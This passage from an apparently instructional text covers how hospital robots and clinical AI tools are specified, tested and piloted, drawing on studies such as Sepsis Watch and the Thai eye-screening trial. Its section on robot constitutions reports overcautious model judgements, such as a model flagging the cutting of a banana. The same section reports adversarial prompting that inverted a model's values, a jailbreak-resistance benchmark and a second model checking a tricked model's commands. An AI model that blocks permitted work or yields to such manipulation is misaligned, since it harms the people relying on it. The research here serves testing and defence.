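The right amount of room can also change in seconds. "Acuity" is how severely ill a patient is and how urgently they need care, and an acuity-aware robot would adjust its route or speed to match. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) describes an intensive care unit where a robot has predicted where several members of staff are going, but they all suddenly rush to one patient's bed to give life-saving treatment. The robot's predictions are then wrong when getting in the way is most dangerous.

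The paper's solution is to add a planner called CoHAN to the software of MARRtina, a bedside robot, so that the robot takes account of how people move and does not treat them simply as obstacles. MARRtina had not yet entered service in a hospital, so this work doesn't show how it would perform in a real emergency.

A better planner can help a robot move among people who are rushing, but it won't determine why they are rushing. The invented robot could learn this from the emergency call system, as requirement D3 assumes, or infer it when several people suddenly run the same way. The call is a clearer signal, but staff may start running before anyone presses the button. Running could also mean that someone is trying to catch an elevator. It makes sense to clear the corridor on either signal, because a false alarm delays the robot only briefly, while a missed emergency could seriously harm a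 patient.

This approach would be harder to use in an emergency department, where several patients may be critically ill at once and staff often hurry. A robot that withdrew every time might never deliver anything. The department would have to decide which movements the robot must make way for and which deliveries are urgent enough to continue, and might decide that a person should carry the urgent ones.

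### Learning from the nurses who run a labour ward

Experts at deciding who needs what first can usually list the factors they consider, but find it harder to explain how they weigh them. On an American labour ward, for example, a resource nurse assigns each patient a nurse and a room. With 20 patients, ten nurses and 20 rooms, there are far too many combinations for a computer to check, and nobody has a formula for a good allocation.

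In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2018) therefore had software learn from examples. Seven resource nurses made 3,013 decisions while running a simulated labour ward for a total of two and a half hours, which represented 60 hours of ward time. For each decision, the software compared the assignment the nurse chose with every other assignment she could have made. It used these pairs to learn which of any two assignments a nurse would prefer. It then recommended the assignment that won the most comparisons.

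The researchers then tested the advice on 24 other nurses and doctors. Each ran the simulated ward for four ten-minute sessions, with suggestions from either a small humanoid robot or a computer. In half the sessions, the suggestions were deliberately bad.

| Source of advice | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 90% | 87% |
| Computer | 87% | 90% |

The differences between the robot and the computer were not statistically significant. High acceptance of the good advice shows that it seemed reasonable to experts, but not that it would have improved patients' care, as the researchers acknowledge. Some of the bad advice was easy to spot, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. Participants still accepted about one in eight of the robot's bad suggestions, which is a reason not to rely on staff to catch every mistake.

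In a three-hour demonstration on a real labour ward, three people asked the robot ten questions. Seven exchanges succeeded, and the other three failed because of background noise. The robot also had to read the handwritten whiteboard that showed where patients and nurses were. In earlier tests it had recognised about 84% of the names, so staff on the ward had to confirm what it read. It could understand only a few kinds of question, a restriction that general-purpose models have since made unnecessary, but a robot still has to hear the question over the noise.

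Imitation can also copy habits that a hospital would not defend. One physician who tried the robot hoped it would share work more evenly, because in some hospitals senior nurses were allowed to have only one patient and junior nurses got the next. Software trained on decisions from such a hospital would learn to favour the senior nurses. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) raises a similar concern that robots in emergency rooms could learn from past behaviour that women tolerate longer waits than men. Before using imitation, a hospital should look for patterns like these in the examples and set limits that the software can't override, such as a maximum wait for any patient.

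At the invented hospital, imitation might help the robot choose the order of its deliveries if the pharmacy has records of thousands of past choices. Imitation would be a bad way to build D1, because the observers recorded only 31 deliveries, which are too few to learn from. The team has also already written that rule down, and a nurse can check a written rule more easily than a learned one.

### Writing principles for a general-purpose model

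Some situations are too unusual for either a rule or a large set of examples. In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English, but general-purpose models can now work from instructions in English. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give such a model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language placed at the start of its instructions. Given an image, a description of the situation and a proposed action, the model judges whether the action breaks a rule.

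The researchers, from Google DeepMind, generated many of these rules from data:

1. They took real images of homes and offices, recorded by robots and by people wearing cameras.
2. One model suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as a small child standing next to the robot, and another edited the image.
3. The first model invented situations to go with the new image, suggested good and bad actions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones.
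4. Software merged the rules, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones.
5. A model looked for situations in which a rule would give the wrong result and amended it, and the process could then repeat.

The fifth step resembles a team's search for defeaters. For example, a robot that must never injure a human might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the model changed the rule to require the robot to minimise harm.

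To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues created the ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an action is undesirable. Some of its questions come from injury reports collected by about 100 American hospitals. With the best of 339 constitutions, the model agreed with people 87.7% of the time, compared with 83.6% without one. Part of this difference may come from the wording, because the model was given a vaguer question when it had no constitution. Picking the best of so many constitutions also overstates how well that one would do on new questions.

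Constitutions helped most when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey any constitution it had. Agreement stayed at 80.9% with the best constitution but fell to 33.6% without one. The paper's headline figure of 84.3% averages the best constitution's results in the two conditions.

That constitution had 128 rules and almost 300,000 characters, which is too long for a ward manager to review properly and slow for a robot to process. A shorter one, with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters, averaged 82.3%. Under ordinary conditions, a two-rule constitution about acting like a good person scored 88.8%, slightly more than the longest one. Detailed rules are therefore most useful as protection against a model whose judgement has gone wrong.

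General rules can also fail on a particular ward. One generated constitution tells the robot to "communicate clearly and obtain consent before performing any actions". At the invented station, a robot that followed this literally would interrupt the nurse's call to ask for consent to wait. In a live test of another constitution, the model flagged cutting a banana as a problem because it classed the banana as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review and edit a constitution for their own setting. They point out that robots in a factory might need to freeze when people are near, while robots in a hospital may need to keep working. They did not intend their own examples for use where safety depends on them.

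Newer versions of the benchmark focus more on physical danger. For ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, gave models written limits, such as the heaviest object a robot could lift, and asked them to point to suitable objects in an image. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The three leading models identified the likely injury in more than 90% of written scenarios, but all the model families did worse on video, where GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower. These were the models available in September 2025, and later ones may do better. Still, a hospital should test a model on video from its own corridors, because a good score on written descriptions may be a poor guide to what the model can see.

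Google DeepMind has since added two more tests. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that ASIMOV-Agentic came with the Gemini Robotics 2 release in July 2026. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November, measures how well a robot's model resists attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. Google reported 99.5% resistance for one of its Gemini 4 models, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). This resistance is useful in a building where many strangers can talk to the robot, but the score doesn't show whether the robot will interrupt a nurse at a bad moment. *ARC* notes that testing a model does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

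### Using several mechanisms on one robot

A hospital can use more than one mechanism. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier version of Google's robot models, describes several layers of safety. The model checks whether an action is safe before the robot takes it, while separate low-level systems handle physical dangers such as collisions.

The invented robot could use a similar arrangement. The emergency stop would work independently of everything else. A guardrail would enforce D1, D2, D3 and the locked-drawer rule, and the planner would use the ward's chosen weight when the robot passes people. A general-purpose model would handle only requests that the rules don't cover, and the guardrail would check its proposals before the robot acted. The guardrail would keep the drawer locked even if a visitor persuaded the model that she was a nurse.

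Sermanet and colleagues tried a related safeguard, using a second model to check the commands of a model that an attacker had tricked. The second model caught all the dangerous commands in seven driving situations when it had a suitable constitution, and also when it had no constitution but was asked to reason step by step and warned about tricks. Seven cases are too few to show how often such a check would fail, and the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. For something as simple as a drawer lock, an ordinary program is easier to trust.

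The layers can also conflict. During a resuscitation, D3 requires the robot to clear the corridor, but the planner may delay the robot because the only way out passes close to a patient. The guardrail therefore needs a way to lower the social weight during an emergency without disabling the emergency stop.

Engineers also have to decide what each layer does when a sensor fails. If the microphone at the nurses' station stops working, the software could take the silence to mean that nobody is talking and start announcing routine deliveries over every conversation. It would be better to record the value as unknown and have the robot send a message, as it does when staff are occupied. The robot should also report the fault, because staff who receive only messages may not realise that the microphone has failed.

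## Testing the behaviour before and during a pilot

To test how the hypothetical robot behaves when its microphone is broken, the team can unplug the microphone and send the robot to deliver a box of vitamins while two people talk at the nurses' station. The robot should send a message and report the fault. This test takes ten minutes and involves no patients, but it doesn't show whether a busy nurse would read the message.

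### Six tests, from a staged scene to a working ward

It makes sense to start with cheap tests that disturb nobody, and to put the robot among patients only after it passes them.

| Test | At the invented station | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios | Colleagues act out a telephone call, a visitor's approach or a resuscitation | The robot meets the requirement in that scene | Scenes nobody scripted, and people who aren't acting |
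| Simulation | Software replays the scene thousands of times with more people and slower elevators | Unusual combinations of events don't make the robot break its rules | Whether real people behave like the simulated ones |
| Human operator behind the robot | An operator steers the robot past nurses | People accept the behaviour | Whether software can produce it |
| Running without acting on results | Sensors log when the robot would have spoken, but nothing speaks | The robot interprets this ward correctly | How people respond |
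| Small pilot | One robot makes real deliveries on one ward for a few weeks | Staff and robot can do the job together | Other wards, rare events and whether goodwill lasts |
| Observation during the pilot | A fieldworker watches and interviews people | Who does the extra work, and how people get round problems | How often this happens when nobody is watching |

Teams can take some of their test scenes from published guidelines. In 2025, Anthony Francis and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating social navigation, which means moving among people in a way that respects their norms. They describe standard encounters, such as a head-on meeting in a hallway or a blind corner, and recommend asking people for ratings. In *Look Further* (2026), Shiba, Obata and colleagues used those two encounters to test a delivery robot for apartment buildings in Woven City, a Toyota development where residents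 try out new technology. They left out crowds and doorways, which they did not expect to matter there, but a hospital team would need to include both.

Simulation is easy to repeat, but the simulated pedestrians are its weak point. For instance, most of the learned controllers that Trepella and colleagues tried stopped reaching their goals when used outside simulation.

A trial in which an operator drives the robot can help engineers choose a value, such as how far from a person the robot should react, before they design around it. Shiba and colleagues had an operator drive their robot towards ten people in a straight corridor. The robot either stopped at a set distance, kept to one side throughout, or started in the middle and moved aside. Participants generally rated stopping lowest, and some worried that a robot already at the side might suddenly change position. They preferred the robot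 to move aside, but doing so at six metres felt too close, and at ten metres it confused some of them. The engineers therefore designed the robot to react at eight metres. Ten people are too few to choose between eight metres and nine, but early trials had already ruled out two and four metres because the robot's abrupt swerve felt unsafe.

A system that advises staff is well suited to a trial in which it runs but nobody acts on its results. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes such a trial at 12 British screening sites, where an AI system read 9,266 sets of mammograms but did not influence anyone's care. The researchers found that current images differed from the older ones used in training, and they adjusted the threshold at which the system flagged a case.

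The earlier test could not show what doctors would do with the system's advice. In a separate study, pairs of expert readers settled disputed cases after seeing both the AI's recommendation and a human reader's. They overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had recommended calling back a woman who had cancer.

At the invented station, the team could leave a box containing the robot's microphone on the counter for two weeks. The box would log whether it classed staff as busy, while an observer noted what the nurses were doing. Comparing the two records would show how often the robot was likely to interrupt a conversation and how often it would stay silent unnecessarily. Staff would need to know about the microphone and what it stored.

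Before the pilot itself, the hospital should decide who can switch the robot off and make sure that somebody on every shift knows how.

### An accurate eye test in 11 Thai clinics

Observing a tool during a trial can reveal problems that its accuracy figure doesn't reflect. Google developed a tool that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist's assessment. The tool was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

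Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses using an AI tool to screen for diabetic retinopathy in 11 Thai clinics over eight months for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Nurses often had to take photographs in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour. The tool's designers had set it to reject images below a certain quality to protect its accuracy. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, gives a rejection rate of 8% to 39% for the Thai trial, a range that presumably reflects differences between clinics.

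Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it.

The tool processed images on remote computers, so slow connections added to the wait. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and staff had screened only ten in the first two hours. That is 12 minutes per patient, and uploading one image of each eye would account for at most a quarter of that time.

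A week of running the tool without acting on its results would probably have exposed the rejected images and slow uploads. It would not have shown how referrals burdened patients, because nobody would have been referred. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that during the study the researchers stopped automatically referring every patient with an unreadable image, and had eye specialists check the image against the patient's records first. They later held design workshops with nurses, camera operators and specialists at future sites.

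The tool did well in a larger Thai trial (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). Among 7,651 patients at nine clinics, it was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. It caught 91.4% of those cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images as a precaution. By March 2026, Google and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia had provided more than a million screenings (Hassidim and Chou, 2026, *Google Research at The Check Up*). Google has also partnered with the company Perceptra to support about a million screenings in poorer Thai communities over ten years.

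Unreadable images are still a problem. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examines a sample of 4,537 images from a programme that had screened more than 600,000 people. The tool caught 97% of the severe cases among the images it could grade, but it classed 20.9% of the sample as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for human experts. For patients over 60, the tool's rate was 32.5%. A hospital that looked only at the 97% would not know that about a third of its older patients might need another appointment.

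Lowering the quality threshold spares some healthy people unnecessary journeys but may reassure someone who is ill. A cervical screening tool in Bangladesh and Uganda gave a red or green result for every picture, however poor. According to *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening*, experts rejected 38 of the 285 pictures they checked, and the tool had marked 18 of the rejected pictures green, meaning no anomalies. The specification should therefore cover what happens to a patient whose picture fails the quality check, and the pilot should count those patients.

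### Writing an acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion states, before the pilot, which results would allow the robot to stay on the ward. Any single measure of a social requirement can be misleading. The collision count will be zero if staff flatten themselves against the wall whenever the robot approaches. A questionnaire may miss the porters because they had no time to fill it in, and an observer may give too much weight to one dramatic incident.

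The main experiment by Shiba and colleagues shows why a team needs more than one measure. In a mock-up corridor, 42 employees of the company walked towards a robot that kept going, slowed down, stopped, or moved aside from eight metres away. They rated moving aside safer and smoother than the other three behaviours, with averages of 5.15 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness on a seven-point scale. They also rated it more polite than keeping going or slowing down, but its advantage over stopping was not statistically significant. People took about as long to walk the corridor whatever the robot did, so a team that had measured only delays would have concluded that the four behaviours were equally good.

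We can't tell from the ratings why people preferred the robot that moved aside. Shiba and colleagues attribute the preference to its early reaction, but that robot also ran 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the others. One participant liked it because "I have more space for myself". A robot that always stayed close to the wall might have scored nearly as well without detecting anyone eight metres away.

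Suppose the invented ward has a requirement that people can pass the robot in the corridor without having to get out of its way. The team could accept the robot if it meets all three of these conditions:

- In 300 observed passes, nobody has to stop suddenly, step backwards or pull another person clear. At least 60 passes take place at night, and at least 60 involve a bed, a wheelchair or a walking frame.
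- After four weeks, at least three-quarters of the staff who use the corridor give five or more out of seven to the statement "I can get past the robot without thinking about it". The team reports porters' and cleaners' answers separately, and neither group's average is below four.
- A fieldworker who doesn't work for the supplier describes what people do when the robot approaches. The account contains no repeated workaround, such as staff taking a longer route to avoid it.

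The third condition is needed because the robot could meet the first only because wheelchair users have started avoiding the corridor, in which case 300 clean passes would not be reassuring. The ward has to choose the thresholds, and it should do so before anyone sees the results, because a supplier with a robot already in the building will argue that 70% is good enough. The ward also needs to agree on who decides doubtful cases, such as whether a nurse who pauses to let the robot by is getting out of its way or just being polite.

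### What 300 clean passes can show

If the robot completes 300 passes without a bad event, the true rate could still be above zero. Let p be the chance of a bad event on each pass. The chance of n clean passes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit, the team looks for the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 passes, the limit is about 1%. If the true failure rate were any higher, the robot would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests.

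In a corridor where the robot passes people 200 times a day, a rate of one per cent would mean two bad events every day. To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, the team would need 3,000 passes without a bad event, which is more than most observers can watch. Simulation or automatic logging could cover that many passes, but would give weaker evidence about each one.

If one of the 300 passes goes wrong, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The team should then find out why and report the event. If it changes nothing and keeps restarting the count until it gets 300 clean passes in a row, even a fairly bad robot will eventually pass the test.

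The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. With 60 clean passes involving beds, wheelchairs or walking frames, the upper limit for that group is about 5%. If the team never tested at night, it has no limit for nights. The formula assumes that the passes are independent. If the same 12 nurses account for most of them and have learned to sidestep the robot, 300 passes give much less information about how a first-time visitor will fare.

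The same arithmetic applies to medical software. In the Indian sample, the tool referred all 146 patients with severe disease to a specialist, so Brant and colleagues report a miss rate of 0%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2%. Brant and colleagues also estimate, assuming no misses, that the programme has referred at least 22,200 such patients since 2019. At a miss rate of 2%, it would have overlooked about 450 others. The true number may be much lower, but a sample of 146 is too small to rule out 450.

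### Writing up the failures

Counts and ratings cover only what the team decided to measure. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should also report failures as vignettes, short and detailed accounts of a single event and its context. Studies often leave out such failures as outliers, even though the failures may reveal problems the designers never considered.

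Some of their examples come from testing. For an operator-run robot on public transport, they planned to use a language model to answer passengers' unexpected questions. When asked about the experiment, the model invented researchers with names and email addresses. Passengers could not have known these were false, so the team went back to having the operator type the answers, which caused long delays. In another case, a robot built to interview patients repeatedly failed to understand the names of its developer and several international colleagues. Its developer had tested parts of the system separately, but only with generic answers.

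Axelsson and colleagues recommend writing in the first person, including too much detail at first and then cutting what doesn't matter. A reflection follows each account. A fieldworker at the invented station might write:

> "At ten past three the robot stopped at the side of the station and lit up. The nurse was in the end bay, holding the hand of a man who had pulled out his drip. The robot's message buzzed on the device she had left on the counter. A woman in the nearest bed sat up and asked me if somebody had died. I told her it was only a delivery, but I wasn't sure she believed me."

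In the reflection, the fieldworker could add that everyone had assumed the nurse would be carrying her device. The robot's log would show that it sent the message on time, so D1, the delivery rule, would count as satisfied. From the vignette, the team could investigate where nurses keep their devices at night and what a silent light means to a patient who has just woken up.

Like the airport clips, vignettes don't show how common a problem is. Axelsson and colleagues say that vignettes aren't meant to do this, because an event that happened proves that it can happen. That is enough reason to add a scripted scenario. The team should also remove details that could identify a patient.

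Shiba and colleagues excluded one of their 42 participants from the analysis for taking a "clearly provocative stance" towards the robot. This is reasonable when calculating an average, but some people in a hospital will provoke its robot. A paragraph about what this participant did and how the robot reacted might have been more useful to a hospital than another rating.

### Checking claims about saved time

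Hospitals usually buy delivery robots to save staff time, so a pilot should measure whether they do. The claimed saving for the Moscow robots is almost 3,000 hours over 4,590 deliveries, or about 39 minutes per delivery.

Walking explains only part of that saving. Even at the hospital with the longer trips, the robots travelled about 630 metres per delivery, according to Moskva News Agency. Walking that far takes roughly nine minutes. Staff may also have waited for elevators or queued at the laboratory, but the agency doesn't report how the city calculated the saving.

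The loads averaged about half a kilogram, and more than 60% of the deliveries were for laboratories. One person could easily have carried several such loads at once, so counting each robot delivery as a separate human journey would exaggerate the time saved. The city's total also covers only successful deliveries, and it is unclear whether the city subtracted the time staff spent loading or rescuing the robots. The city says that staff were satisfied in a survey, but that doesn't show how many hours the robots saved.

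A better estimate would start from this calculation:

time saved = items delivered × (staff time per item by hand − staff time per item with the robot)

Before the robot arrives, observers should time a sample of ordinary trips, including the waiting, and record how many items people carry. During the pilot, they should time everything staff do for the robot, such as loading, unloading, cleaning and freeing it when it gets stuck. Because some weeks are busier than others, it helps to collect the same figures on a similar ward without a robot.

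Suppose that in the invented hospital, a delivery by hand takes nine minutes of staff time. With the robot, loading takes two minutes and unloading one, and one delivery in 20 needs a 15-minute rescue, which adds an average of 45 seconds. The robot saves five and a quarter minutes per item, so 4,590 deliveries would save about 400 hours. But if porters used to carry three items on each nine-minute trip, delivery by hand took only three minutes per item, and the robot would add 45 seconds of staff time per item.

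The hospital should also report which staff saved time. A total can hide work that moved from one group to another, for instance if porters make fewer trips but nurses now unload the drawer. Saved time is also more useful in one block. A nurse who no longer has to leave the ward for 15 minutes can do something else, but 30 seconds saved at 30 different moments may go unused.

### Taking the results to another ward or country

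A robot that passes its pilot on one ward may fail on another, as TUG did, so the team needs to know which results depend on where the tests were run.

Some social conventions depend on the country. The Woven City robot moves to the left when it meets someone, because that is the custom in Japan. In an American hospital, the same movement would put it in the path of people keeping to the right. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, report that people tend to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and on the left in Singapore, Japan and India. They also cite a large study which found that the distance people prefer to keep from others varies with country, age and gender. A ward that adopts another hospital's robot should therefore choose its own weight for personal space.

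ACME is a dataset of how people and robots move around one another. Eight teams in five countries collected it with seven types of robot, including robot dogs and suitcase-shaped guides. It contains more than 29 hours of recordings from the robots and 43.5 hours of pedestrian movements filmed from above. Human operators controlled the robots, and some teams also recorded what the robots said to people in their way. Marpally and colleagues found that models that predict pedestrian movement do not transfer well between cultures or places.

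A hospital could use the data to check whether its robot's software wrongly predicts which side people will walk on. It would learn less about wards, because the sites are seven university campuses and a science museum, and the teams sought out crowds. Few people in those places are likely to be pushing a bed or learning to walk again after surgery.

Results can fail to transfer even within one building. When Shiba and colleagues moved their test from the straight corridor to a blind corner, participants no longer clearly preferred any of the robot's behaviours, and many barely noticed a difference. Reacting early doesn't help when a wall hides the person until the last moment, so the researchers suggest trying lights or sounds there instead. In a hospital, a sound at every corner could wake patients, so the team would need to test that separately.

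Test results also depend on who takes part and on the test conditions. Shiba and colleagues recruited employees in their twenties to fifties and excluded anyone who had lived in Japan for less than a year, so that participants would know the local customs. This made the comparison cleaner, but hospitals also treat visitors from abroad. The researchers call for further tests with children, older people and people with disabilities. The robot in their study travelled at only 0.4 metres a second in a corridor they assumed would not be crowded, so a faster robot on a busy ward might need to react from further away.

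Francis and colleagues list "contextual appropriateness" among their eight principles for evaluating social navigation, meaning that good behaviour depends on the culture, the environment, the task and the people involved. When a team moves the robot, it can check these four factors for changes and repeat the tests that any change affects. If the invented hospital extends its deliveries to a ward arranged in pods, the result for the drawer lock should still hold, since neither the lock nor the way nurses identify themselves has changed. But the robot may no longer have eight metres of clear view, so the team has to restart its count of corridor passes.

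## Collecting feedback and revising the specification after deployment

A pilot lasts a few weeks, but people go on adjusting to a system for months, and some of those adjustments show what the specification left out. This happened at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina with Sepsis Watch, a system that warns staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sepsis Watch went live in November 2018, and the team recorded in unusual detail what it changed and why.

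### Why nurses phoned the doctors

No single test confirms sepsis, and a patient can deteriorate within hours. Once doctors recognise it, treatment follows a "bundle" of steps with deadlines, including blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. Duke had already tried an automatic warning for patients who were getting worse. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the warning's pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

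The new project began in 2016 with a proposal from frontline physicians. Clinicians told the team that most treatment failures came from poor follow-up, not from failing to detect sepsis. The team therefore designed much of the software to track whether staff had completed each step of treatment.

The model reads a patient's medical history, vital signs, test results and medication from the electronic record. Every hour, it estimates how likely an adult in the emergency department is to meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within four hours. A separate program checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets them. A tablet shows a red card for a patient whose estimated risk is above 60% and a black card for one who already meets the criteria. At the 60% threshold, only about one high-risk warning in five was correct.

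The warnings went to rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. The nurse on duty checked the cards and phoned the emergency physician in charge of each flagged patient. The physician decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis, and the nurse then tracked the treatment until it ended. Routing the warnings through one nurse was meant to spare the busy emergency staff another stream of pop-ups.

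*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how clinicians shaped the details of a sepsis tool. The clinicians agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and seven more were at high risk. Designers met the nurses repeatedly to revise the screens. The first version let a nurse "snooze" a patient, which hid the patient from the application for 12 hours. The second version removed this option so that every patient stayed visible.

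For three months before the launch, the system ran on live data without guiding care. In the last four of those weeks, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the emergency physicians, who had had little contact before. The whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the time of students and trainees.

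### Repair work and the people who did it

Even after this preparation, the nurses had the awkward job of phoning doctors they barely knew to discuss patients they had never seen, because of a score they could not explain.

Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, found that nurses worked out among themselves how to make the calls. They often grouped several patients from one area of the department into a single call, and avoided calling just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. Many read the patient's record first, so that they could mention a cough or antibiotics already given and show that this was not a "cold call". The designers had not planned for this reading, but it became a regular part of the job.

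Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, in a report for the research institute Data & Society, use the term "repair work" for the effort people make to fit a new system into existing roles and relationships. Sepsis Watch had disrupted the usual lines of communication, because a nurse was now prompting a doctor about a diagnosis. They found that the nurses did most of the repair work and that organisations often overlook and undervalue it.

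Repair work can also delay care for patients. Nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record before phoning about a high-risk patient, which used up some of the time gained by the early warning. Holding one patient's warning to combine it with another's could do the same. Sandhu did not measure these delays. A specification could let nurses remain courteous while limiting the delay, for example by letting them group calls only if no patient waits more than 15 minutes.

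### What the doctors and nurses thought

Sandhu interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses between January and April 2019. The nurses generally found the tool accurate and easy to use, and some enjoyed the detective work. The physicians were less convinced. One said that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later. The model uses doctors' actions as evidence, so they sometimes received warnings about problems they already suspected. Another physician had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving any call about them.

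One physician described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". But physicians also said they were more likely to ignore pop-ups, whereas a person on the phone got their attention. Early on, some worried that they could be sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

Three of the eight nurses and one of the seven physicians had helped develop the system, which may explain part of the difference between the groups. Sandhu did not interview patients or the emergency department's bedside nurses. The study is most useful for the problems it uncovered, several of which the team acted on. Nurses no longer had to phone a physician who had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment, which removed some of the calls in which physicians learned nothing new.

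### Whether care improved

In Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, a Duke manager reported that staff had completed the treatment bundle for 28% of sepsis patients from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018, and for 63% over the next two quarters.

These results were preliminary. If the quarters follow the calendar, the second period includes about five weeks before the launch. Nurses were also trained on sepsis at around the same time, and staff got weekly reports on their performance, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the model. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. Sendak and colleagues give a baseline of 51% for completing three of the steps within three hours, and comparing that with the later 63% would show a much smaller and equally unreliable improvement.

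Bundle completion also doesn't measure survival. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the system, estimated that it could save eight lives a month. The institute's project page later reported that three-hour bundle compliance had doubled, but it gives no figure for deaths. Duke University registered a trial, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, with deaths in hospital as a secondary outcome, and a copy of the register entry lists the trial as completed.

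Studies of other sepsis systems have had mixed results. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced a model. Bundle compliance rose by 5 percentage points and deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 points. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses reported telling a doctor about the warning, which they did in about 55% of cases. But *Assessing the early sepsis warning system in the emergency department* found no significant change in deaths among 4,028 patients. These results support including the people who pass on warnings in a hospital's evaluation of the system.

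### Nurses and AI alerts in 2026

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, from early 2026, shows what can happen where nurses have less say. At a hospital in Nevada a few years earlier, a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and feared the fluid would end up in her lungs, so he refused, even when the charge nurse insisted. A physician who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

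This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. If it is accurate, the alert correctly drew attention to a very sick patient, and the problem was a protocol that required staff to act on it before a doctor had seen her. At Duke, a physician had to agree before anyone began treatment for sepsis.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated that half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required bedside staff to check every one, which took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Duke's red cards probably had a higher false alarm rate, yet the nurses who handled them were mostly positive. The two rates may not measure the same thing, but the comparison suggests that the number of false alarms matters less than who has to check them and what other work that person has to leave undone.

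At another Californian hospital, UC Davis, nurses tried a chest sensor called BioButton that sent vague alerts about changes in vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, asked how it would work on different body types and how fast nurses had to respond. She felt managers saw such questions as resistance to technology. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Nurses had asked questions before the rollout that pointed to this weakness.

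### Feedback channels and what they miss

A hospital that wants to hear such questions needs several ways to collect them, because each one favours certain people and events.

| Channel | What it over-represents | What it under-represents |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Dramatic events, and staff who know how to file a report | Small daily annoyances, and anything that happens to visitors |
| Overrides and mutes recorded by the system | Whatever the system does most often | People without access to the controls, and the reason for each override |
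| Short ratings | People who are delighted or furious | People too busy to answer |
| Repeat observation | The hours and places the observer chose | Rare events, and what people do when nobody is watching |
| Staff meetings | Senior and confident speakers on the day shift | Night staff, contract cleaners and criticism of anyone in the room |

Duke used most of these methods. The nurses' tablet had a link to a two-minute survey, and staff could also raise problems by email or in regular meetings. But the emergency physicians didn't use the tablet, so the survey was a poor way to learn that the calls annoyed them, and the interviews worked better.

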